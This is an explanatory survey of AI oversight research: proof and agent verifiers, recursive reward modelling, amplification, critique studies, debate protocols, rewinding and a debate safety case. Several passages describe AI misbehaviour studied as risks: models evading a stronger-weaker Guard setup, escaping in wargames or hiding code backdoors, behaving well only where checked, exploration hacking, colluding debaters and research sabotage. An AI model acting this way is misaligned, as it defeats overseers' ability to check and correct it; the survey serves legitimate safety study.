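A proof checker can also be built to reject any proof with a step it can't justify. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) used an AI agent that worked this way. The agent had to expand each step into a fuller argument without changing its approach, and list what the step takes from earlier in the proof and from outside it. For every outside theorem, the agent had to give a proof or a precise source and confirm that the theorem's conditions hold.

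Sun tested the method on 21 proofs from the First Proof challenge, whose problems come from mathematicians' current research. The agent rejected all 10 invalid proofs, including one that every simpler method had accepted, apparently because it presented false mathematics in a rigorous style. But the agent also rejected 3 of the 11 valid proofs, because they relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. In one field, for example, specialists assume that certain groups are linear, although the general definition doesn't require it. The agent accepted the proof that relied on this convention once it had the reference solution.

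It scored 18 out of 21 overall, wrongly rejecting 3 of the 11 valid proofs. A plainer method, in which the model read the proof sentence by sentence, got the same score but missed one invalid proof and rejected two valid ones. With so few proofs, the difference between the methods could easily be chance. Rejecting 3 of 11 valid proofs, or about 27%, is also far above the 5% that Nie and colleagues allow. Such strictness suits someone who is about to rely on a proof more than someone searching for rare discoveries.

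Sun points out a further weakness in the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find flaws or gaps, possibly because it had seen public discussion of the proofs.

### Checking what an agent did

An agent that uses a computer to buy a face wash may produce dozens of screenshots and a message saying that it succeeded. A verifier has to work out whether it did. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one called the Universal Verifier.

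The verifier first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, because when the same model call wrote the criteria and scored the attempt, it tended to fit the criteria to what the agent had done. The verifier then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion, since the decisive one may come in the middle of the sequence, and relies on them over the agent's own account. A separate pass checks for side effects the user didn't request, such as buying a warranty along with the product.

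The verifier gives separate verdicts on process and outcome. An agent that finds the right face wash but can't get past a login page gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. A single combined verdict would either penalize the agent for an obstacle outside its control or count the task as done when the user didn't get the face wash.

Rosset and colleagues compared the outcome verdicts with human labels on 140 attempts of their own and 106 from an outside company. The results include the two older verifiers with their original models and with GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses.

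| Verifier | Failures accepted (own set, outside set) | Successes rejected (own set, outside set) |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, original | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebJudge, original | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| WebVoyager with GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
| WebJudge with GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

A better model explains only part of the drop in false positives. The Universal Verifier still rejects almost a third of real successes. In training, this may be better than accepting more failures, because generators can learn to exploit false positives. But it makes the verifier a misleading measure of an agent's ability. At the error rates on the first set, an agent that succeeds half the time would appear to succeed about 35% of the time.

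Human labels are also less reliable here than in mathematics. People disagree about whether an agent has completed a task if it booked the right table through the wrong website. The verifier agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. After seeing the verifier's reasoning, people changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute this to failures that people had missed, though some people may have deferred to the verifier.

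### When every attempt makes the same mistake

Reports and spreadsheets are harder still to check, because they contain many claims and a screenshot can't show whether a revenue figure is right. In *VERIHARNESS*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model can check such work without help from a stronger judge. They had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt a set of banking, law and consulting tasks ten times each. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one attempt had the right value in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%.

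VeriHarness uses the same model in two roles. In the first, the model checks claims on which the attempts disagree against the source files. If two attempts give revenue of 100 million and a third gives 120 million, it might find that the first two used an outdated draft. In the second, it looks for errors in claims that all the attempts share, such as a figure in dollars that should be in euros. Across five benchmarks, choosing among ten attempts in this way raised Opus 4.8's average score from 49.6 to 53.7, and then correcting the chosen attempt raised it to 56.1. Always picking the best attempt would have given 63.1.

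On the tasks from banking, law and consulting, selection gained 6.1 points when the attempts disagreed and only 0.6 when they gave the same answer. The second role never overturned a correct shared claim, but it failed to overturn many wrong ones. In about 70% of those failures, it had checked an intermediate result, found it correct and missed an error in a later step.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by letting the model write new checking instructions for itself after seeing which errors it had missed. Separate runs on two benchmarks both produced the rule that a recalculation matching the shared answer doesn't confirm that answer. The instructions raised scores on new tasks, but the model could write them only because a grader with the correct answers had shown it where it went wrong.

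## Can people check hard work by training AI helpers in stages?

The verifiers in the previous section learned from experts' grades or reference answers, but developers have neither for work that no expert can judge. Recursive reward modelling is a proposal in which people would gradually work up to judging such work, with help from AI trained on easier evaluation tasks.

### How recursive reward modelling works

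*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from a reward model trained on people's ratings, as in RLHF. People first use such a model to train an agent A₁ on a task they can judge unaided. At each later stage k, the previous agent A₍k−1₎ helps them judge the work of a new agent A₍k₎. The helper might summarise a long document, look something up or solve a part of the problem that the person has split off, but the person still gives the rating.

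Suppose a model writes a 300-page report on whether an old dam can stay in service, and an engineer has two days to judge it. The stages might go like this:

1. People train three helpers. One compares a claim with its cited source, and a person can check its verdict by opening the source. One recalculates statistics, and people can test it on small sets of data. One looks for gaps between the evidence and the conclusions, and a person can often confirm a gap once she has seen it.
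2. A new model learns to review whole reports. The engineer rates its reviews, using the three helpers to find out whether it missed a bad source, a wrong figure or a faulty inference.
3. The trained reviewer helps her judge something harder still, such as a repair programme for every dam in the country, which rests on hundreds of reports.

By the third stage she reads few of the reports and opens hardly any of the sources. Leike and colleagues expect the person's share of the work to shrink like this, and compare it to a company where each manager evaluates only the people directly below them.

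In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) described the stages as levels. People can judge level-one tasks alone, level-two tasks with a level-one helper, and so on. He pointed out that it is hard to know which level a task belongs to, and therefore when to trust the helper. A model may be better than its supervisors at telling the levels apart, so it could learn to behave well only on tasks they can check. He also guessed that evaluation gets worse at higher levels, as it seems to in large institutions.

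### Iterated amplification

A closely related proposal uses the helpers to produce answers instead of judging them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a question into smaller ones, gives those to copies of the current model and combines their replies. The model then learns to predict the combined answer directly. This makes it a slightly better assistant for the next round, when the person and the copies can answer slightly harder questions.

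For the dam, the engineer might ask one copy how strong the concrete is and another how large a flood to expect, then write the conclusion herself. She has to assemble a good answer in amplification, whereas recursive reward modelling only requires her to recognise one. Leike and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification that learns from rewards instead of imitation.

Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on five small computing problems. In one, the model had to follow a chain of up to 64 steps through a scrambled list of numbers. A 64-step chain splits easily into two 32-step chains. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, compared with tens of millions of worked answers for ordinary training. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiment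 doesn't show that people can split up real problems.

### What the proposal assumes

Both methods need tasks that divide into parts, and recursive reward modelling also needs evaluation to be easier than doing the task. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that for some questions, checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as finding the answer. They argue that evaluation is easier again if the model must also explain its answer, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce.

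The parts of the evaluation must also cover everything that matters. If none of the engineer's helpers looks for omissions, a model can earn a high rating for a report that leaves out earthquakes, because every source, figure and inference in it could still be sound. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for what the division misses.

Finally, mistakes must not grow from stage to stage. A source-checking helper that overlooks retracted studies would lead the engineer to reward reviews that overlook them too, and the reviewer would then make the same mistake in its work on the national programme. Leike and colleagues left open whether such errors accumulate or training can reduce them.

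### How errors build up

Suppose each stage has a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw, the flaws are independent, and any one of them spoils the final result. The chance that all n stages succeed is then 0.95ⁿ. If a check after each stage detects 80% of flaws and people repair every flaw detected, the chance of an unrepaired flaw falls from 5% to 1% per stage. If the check detects 40%, the chance falls to 3%.

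| Stages | No check | Check finds 40% of flaws | Check finds 80% of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 86% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 74% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 54% | 82% |

Even a mediocre check helps a lot over a long chain of stages. DeepSeek's meta-verification applies this kind of check to a single stage by having a second model judge whether reported errors are real.

The table assumes that a flaw at one stage doesn't affect the next. But if the stages grow less reliable because each learns from the one before, the chance of a flaw might start at 1% and double at each stage, reaching 16% at the fifth. The chance that all five succeed would then be 72%, compared with 95% if the chance of a flaw stayed at 1%. If shared blind spots make all the stages tend to fail on the same projects, more projects than the table suggests will have no flaws, but a checker with the same blind spots will find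 few of the flaws in the rest.

### Early experiments with AI helpers

OpenAI ran the best-known early tests between 2021 and 2024, with models far weaker than today's. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise novels by splitting each book into about 200 short passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. People could judge any one step without reading the book. Reading and summarising a whole book took them over 13 hours, more than 50 times as long as a single step.

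The researchers tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for it to have seen in training. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human summaries did, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than people's.

Errors did build up, and summaries of whole books scored lower than the work at any individual step. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand for a dance, and the model, seeing only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. People rating the next step compared its output with the summaries below it, not the book, so they could not catch such a mistake. Wu and colleagues thought that letting raters consult the original text might have helped. Training on the upper steps as well as the lower ones did not help, possibly because people agreed less about summaries when the material beneath them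 was muddled.

The assumption that a task splits into parts is also less reliable for novels. A slow build-up of resentment may be central to a book, yet each sign of it may be too small to mention in a chapter summary.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, studied a single stage of help. People looked for flaws in short summaries, with or without eight criticisms written by a model. Those who had the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. To check whether people were just accepting bad criticisms, the researchers had some writers plant a subtle flaw in their summaries. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it.

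The same study found that a model's private score for an answer was a better guide to the answer's quality than the criticisms the model wrote. There was no clear sign that this gap closed in larger models. This is a problem for any AI helper, because a person can't check a flaw that the helper detects but doesn't describe.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) also used planted flaws to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises code. Contractors added subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug and then rated criticisms of the altered code. The researchers used the ratings to train a reward model, which they then used to train CriticGPT. CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring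 errors, people preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person who read its criticism found a serious flaw in 24% of cases. A second contractor working without criticisms rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison overstates the critic's effect on human judgement, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. It is still evidence that the critic was good at choosing answers to recheck.

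CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and settings that made it catch more real bugs also made it report more false ones. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports. The team didn't test whether the improved ratings would train a model to write better code, and described criticism as only the first step of recursive reward modelling.

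### When help makes people overconfident

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results from people who lacked the knowledge to judge the questions themselves. In one study, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after talking to a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

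In a second study, people checked the model's answers by searching online, and some also received its guidance on how to do the research. The guidance did not help overall. With or without it, people became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. They probably did better partly because people answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This stops working once the model can answer every question the person can.

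The results may differ from those of the OpenAI studies because people had to judge different things. A programmer can run the code to confirm a reported bug, but a layperson reading a persuasive argument about medicine may have nothing to test it against. If so, a helper at any stage is useful only when its findings come with something the person can check.

### Is a critique easier to judge than an answer?

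If people can't judge an answer, they might still be able to judge a criticism of it, or a criticism of that criticism. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) with 32 graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some people answered the questions directly. Others saw two of those answers with their reasoning, wrote a critique and chose an answer. Others also saw two critiques before choosing an answer.

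People at later stages see more of other people's work, so they should do better even if judging critiques is no easier. The researchers therefore also took majority votes among critiques, with about the same total effort as one critique of critiques. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Answering | Critiquing answers | Critiquing critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
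| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

The extra level always helped, but the gain over a vote was between zero and four points, where one question is worth about 1.6 points. People spent less time on critiques of critiques in Chinese reading, but slightly more in mathematics.

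In another experiment, people judged the work of two Qwen2.5 models on harder mathematics and English questions, which the models answered better than the people did. Judging the models' critiques instead of their answers raised people's accuracy by 1.6 to 7.8 points in three of four comparisons and lowered it by 3.1 points in the other. Moving from those critiques to critiques of them lowered accuracy in three of the four.

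Models working without people mostly failed to improve on their first answers. When Qwen2.5-14B, one of the better models at this, was given one right and one wrong response to a hard question, it chose the correct answer only 55.5% of the time. When both responses were wrong, it found the right answer in about 1% of cases.

Critiquing a critique was therefore somewhat easier for people, at least for one level, but not reliably easier for these models, which are now old. A narrower version of the idea has better support, because in the 2026 tests of OSVerify described earlier, a model was much better at judging one specific alleged error than at judging a whole proof. When the alleged error is specific, the judge knows where to look, but with a general critique it may still have to solve most of the original problem.

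### Chains in which each model oversees a stronger one

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a whole chain of overseers would succeed. They treat each step as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a stronger model called Houdini, which tries to evade it. If the Guard wins, Houdini becomes the trusted Guard for the next, still stronger model. Each player has an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. With ratings G and H, the Guard wins with probability

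p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

and the chain succeeds only if the Guard wins every step, so the probabilities multiply.

More steps make each game easier but add more chances to fail. Suppose the Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, perhaps because hiding a flaw is harder than finding one. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, and that the final model is 800 points more capable than the first Guard.

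| Steps | Chance of winning each step | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps work best here, but the chain still fails two times in three. If Houdini had the advantage at equal ability, splitting the gap into steps would make failure more likely.

Engels and colleagues measured real win rates by having language models play four games against each other. They then fitted lines to show how skill in each role rises with general ability, which they measured using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. They used those lines to calculate how successful the best chain would be across a 400-point rating gap, at which voters should prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven.

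| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Success generally falls as the gap widens, and in debate it levels off at about 50%.

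The games differ in which player benefits more from greater ability. In debate and the wargame, stronger Guards did better, while stronger Houdinis gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, Houdini gained more than the Guard because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked at all, not because they hid their faults better.

These percentages are projections, because the researchers tested single steps, not a chain of them. They prompted the models to misbehave, whereas a model that learned to deceive in training might do so more skilfully or in other ways. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a model becomes fully trustworthy once a Guard has beaten it. It also leaves out people, who in recursive reward modelling could test each helper on problems with known answers before relying on it at the next stage.

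## Why might a weak judge be able to decide a debate between stronger models?

A person judging a debate relies on two models with opposite interests, whereas in recursive reward modelling she relies on helpers she has already tested. The two models are about equally strong, both know more than she does, and each is rewarded for persuading her. The hope is that models trained this way will tell the truth because an opponent would expose a lie.

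### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic game:

1. Both models see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains exactly as much reward as the loser loses.

The rules allow both models to give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. People judge some of the debates, and a reward model trained on their verdicts can judge the rest. Once the debating models are trained, developers can use their answers without running any debates.

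Take the old dam from the previous section. One model, Alice, says that it can stay in service, and the other, Bob, says that it can't. Alice's argument is a tree of claims:

- The dam can stay in service.
  - The concrete is sound.
  - The spillway can carry the largest likely flood.
    - The spillway carries 1,000 cubic metres of water a second.
    - The largest likely flood is 900 cubic metres a second.
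      - The river records since 1950 include every major flood.
  - The gates open and close reliably.

Bob attacks the claim about the spillway, then the size of the flood, then the records, which he says omit a 1998 flood that destroyed the gauge. The engineer looks up 1998 to see whether he is right. She settles a dispute about a 300-page report by reading one page, without looking at the concrete or the gates.

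She can ignore the other claims because Bob chose which one to attack. If the concrete had been an easier target, a capable opponent would have attacked it instead. Bob's failure on the point he thought weakest would therefore be evidence for the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who can't tell whether an expert's move is good can still count the score at the end of a game between two experts.

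A weak judge can decide the debate only under strict rules. A debater loses by losing on one claim, even if the rest of the argument stands, or by abandoning a claim and trying another. The approach also depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as an empirical question, and the answer may differ between subjects.

### The complexity result

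Theory can show how much an opponent adds if a program H, which runs in polynomial time, takes the place of the human judge. On its own, H can settle problems in P. If Alice supplies a piece of evidence x, it can settle problems in NP, because the answer is "yes" when some x makes H accept. If Bob can then reply with y, the answer to a question q is "yes" when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts.

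Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play leads to the right answer. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

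For example, suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below 100. There are 25, but Alice says there are 26. She has to split the range in two and give a count for each part, and Bob picks a part where her count is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 26 | 25 | 15 in 0–49, 11 in 50–99 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 10 | 6 in 50–74, 5 in 75–99 |
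| 75–99 | 5 | 4 | 2 in 75–86, 3 in 87–99 |
| 87–99 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 87–92, 2 in 93–99 |
| 93–99 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 93–95, 1 in 96–99 |
| 93–95 | 1 | 0 | 93 is prime, 94 and 95 are not |

The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and that 93 is 3 × 31. About 30 splits would be enough for a range of a billion numbers. If Alice had given the true counts, Bob would have had no false count to pick.

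The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the example, Bob has to know the true count for every range.
- The judge applies H without error. People often don't, because they tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.
- The judge can check the final point. Nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss that the judge will never see.
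- The process in dispute involves no chance. In a simulation with random events, Alice could choose a run of luck in which every step is plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely.

Irving and colleagues call the PSPACE result an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. They also doubt whether people can serve as the judge. In a debate about a very long proof, the last dispute might be whether one line follows from three others, all full of terms the judge doesn't know. She may be able to settle it by logic alone, but a skilled debater might also hide a flaw from her.

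### When neither debater can find the error

Real debaters have limited computing power, so a debater may know that an opponent's answer is wrong without knowing where the argument fails. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a number x that is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters can run a standard test that quickly shows x isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors.

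Alice claims that x is prime anyway. She divides the numbers up to the square root of x, where the smaller factor must lie, into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false. Bob would have to find the factor to know which one, and a widely used form of encryption relies on nobody being able to do that. He has to guess, and Alice then divides the range he chose into ten more. They repeat this until the judge has a single number to check. That number almost certainly isn't a factor, so Alice wins.

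This is an obfuscated argument, meaning that both debaters know it contains an error but neither can find it efficiently. Bob can say there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, sound argument. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checks will hold up. In this example, Bob could instead explain the test that shows x isn't prime. He couldn't do this if he recognised the wrong answer from long experience that he was unable to break down into steps.

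Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into the problem in 2020, in debates between people. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues consider it the main reason a debate might reach a different verdict from a full examination of every argument (*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, 2025). It affects iterated amplification too, since the person there also depends on how someone has split up the question.

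### Writing out the whole argument

A debater could hide an error by splitting the problem badly. One solution is to make that debater, Alice, write out her entire argument so that her opponent, Bob, can check every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) assumes that both models can predict how a person would judge any single step. In the simplest case, Bob points to a step that a person would reject, and a person then judges that step.

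The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If a problem takes T steps to solve, the honest debater can win in time roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however large T is. For example, a model might draft a contract hundreds of pages long, in which a misplaced comma could cost millions, and a person would judge only a few sentences of it. The guarantee also holds when people's judgements vary at random, and the researchers formalised that theorem in Lean.

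The drawback is the length of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model's own reasoning may be short, while a version that people could judge would be far too long for the model to write. If every claim rests on ten others and this continues for six levels, the opposing debater would have to check a million claims at the bottom, even though a person would judge only one.

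### Asking Bob for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and others proposed in 2025, keeps the tree of claims but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part to argue about next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns a reward if his later estimates, or a human judgement in the last round, differ from that probability in the direction she named.

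In the example of the factors, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. This is consistent with his certainty that x isn't prime. Suppose Alice picks a range, says that 90% is too low, and the judge could settle the matter at once. She would gain 0.1 if the range had no factor and lose 0.9 if it had one. Her average gain would be

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

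She could do better only if she knew something about where the factor is. Bob now only has to be uncertain by the right amount, rather than find the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works against any strategy Alice might use. There is always a Bob whose probabilities she can't, on average, tell from the truth, and he needs only moderately more computing power than she does. But the bound on his size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. That factor is 64 for two parts and 32,768 for five, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The proof also constructs Bob using the true answers, so it shows that he exists, but developers would have to rely on training to find him.

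The change creates a new risk that Bob will defeat an honest Alice's sound argument by casting a little doubt on many of its parts. Alice can be sure of winning only if she can answer every question in the tree and her argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong.

If a proof needs all q of its steps to hold, ρ is q, so a 1% doubt about each of ten steps can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion. By contrast, suppose a drug counts as working if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to change the majority, so ρ is about 4.

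If Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even when it is correct. This is safe, but it makes the method least useful for arguments like the mathematician's twenty-page proof, where every step has to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The guarantee is also weaker than the one for doubly-efficient debate. It holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds the best reply, whereas both models keep changing during training.

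The main theorem in the 2025 version was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three other researchers found and fixed the mistake, and they became co-authors on the corrected version of July 2026.

### Choosing a claim at random

In October 2026, the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice again splits her claim into parts, but this time she says which parts are true. Bob first works out ρ, the sensitivity of her conclusion to errors in the parts. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part until a person judges the last claim.

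Of the 99 studies, Bob picks one of the 66 that Alice says support the drug. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support the drug, so he has at least a 26% chance of picking one of them. He doesn't need to know anything about the studies to do this. In a tree with d levels of splitting, a single run catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. The table applies this to three levels, with every claim resting on 99 others.

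| What the conclusion requires at each level | ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching a false answer in one run | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the 99 claims, and 66 are true | about 4 | 1 in 64 | about 190 |
| Most of the 99 claims, and only 50 are true | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| All 99 claims | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

The tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom, so in the last case it would be cheaper to check them all.

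The protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but gives a stronger guarantee. The guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. Such an equilibrium should be easier to reach in training. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgements without knowing how people make them. For any given argument, the number of judgements needed grows in proportion to ρ^d. A better method would have to use knowledge of how people judge or exploit the limits of Alice's abilities.

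All these figures assume that the human judge makes no mistakes. An honest Alice then wins every run, so one loss is enough to reject her answer. But if people wrongly rejected 1% of true claims at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 190 runs about 85% of the time. Allowing her a few losses wouldn't help much, because a dishonest Alice might lose only one run in 64.

### Is complexity the right question?

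In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that this theory mostly concerns what a debate can check and neglects what the models can learn from it. Even if a winning strategy exists, training may never find it. They also doubt that future models will outdo people by solving the hardest cases of problems in NP or PSPACE. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve a problem that is intractable in general. They think it probably succeeds because it has learned what natural proteins are like. They conclude that the theory of scalable oversight should be about learning.

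Their own model, published in November 2026, is a first step. Questions arrive one at a time, and the debaters don't know in advance how the judge will respond to their arguments. After each debate they see the verdict but never the true answer. The measure of success is how many wrong answers the debaters propose over time.

Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which opposing debaters can be wrong half the time, no matter how long they continue, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. Cooperating debaters do better because they can choose arguments that reveal how the judge thinks instead of trying to win each round.

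This seriously challenges the idea that debaters should be opponents, but it is hard to act on. The cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the truth, and a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't reward that goal directly. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for appearing honest, but rejected the idea because the models could collude by telling consistent lies.

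The results on mistaken verdicts are more worrying for debate in general. Lechner and colleagues show that if cooperating debaters would make at most d mistakes with a reliable judge, k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers, k wrong labels add little more than k mistakes in the long run. These are worst cases, in which the wrong verdicts come at the most damaging moments. Random errors like those in the earlier training experiments may do much less harm.

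### Rewinding a single model

Debate also assumes that one of the two models will argue for the right answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) drops this assumption and uses a single untrusted model. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model doesn't remember its first answer, so it can't adjust the second to fit.

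Suppose a conclusion depends on a million small human judgements. The model first works out a complete record of how they would turn out. Each time the verifier wants to read an entry, it rewinds the model to the point where it had just finished the record, so the model has to answer as if it had fixed the whole record in advance. The verifier compares a random sample of entries with real human judgements, and a separate procedure checks that the conclusion follows from the record.

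This works only for robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small share ε of the judgements changes. The conclusion can then be false only if more than that share of the record is false. If ε is 5%, a sample of 60 entries has a 95% chance of including a false one, however long the record is.

Guan and colleagues claim that their proof system has several advantages over others. Earlier methods that don't assume a truthful model require much more work from the verifier. The compact proofs used in blockchains rely on cryptographic assumptions, and standard versions of them can't handle a computation that calls on human judgement. On a task that these proofs can handle, the model with rewinding produced its proof about twice as fast as a leading system.

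In another test, an image classifier stood in for human judgement. The verifier typically called it about 76 times, even for a computation that would take 67 million calls to run directly. Excluding a one-time preparation step, the verifier was faster than direct computation only when that computation needed more than about seven million calls.

The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind, which could be a problem for agents that use files or the internet. Someone also has to specify the whole computation in advance. Li and colleagues point out that this kind of robustness implies low sensitivity. Rewinding therefore offers no shortcut for a long proof in which every step must hold.

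### What honest models would require beyond the theorems

Buhl and colleagues describe what a developer would have to show to argue that debate training had made a model safe. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. By honesty they mean giving correct answers. The developer would have to defend four claims:

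1. Training has brought the models close to the best possible play.
2. Models that play this well give correct answers nearly all the time.
3. The agent goes on behaving this way when the company uses it.
4. The few remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The theorems mainly support the second claim. The first could fail because training gets stuck or goes in circles. Irving and colleagues imagine two models that become honest, lose the ability to expose lies, and then start lying again. A model might also deliberately avoid high-reward strategies so that training can't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting exploration hacking, but nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

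A theorem isn't enough to establish even the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out over training, but they expect models to learn to exploit systematic ones. A model that imitates human judges would decide most debates, and it might not reflect their views accurately. Alice could also use a word in different senses in different branches of her argument, and a judge who sees only one branch wouldn't notice. Some true conclusions, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project is worth trying, may be impossible to defend step by step.

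To support the third claim, the company would keep running debates about the agent's answers and actions, and keep retraining the agent, while it works. To support the fourth, the company would run the agent for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, and the agent would send back a research paper. The company would use the paper only if it survived repeated debates, and would then reset the data centre.

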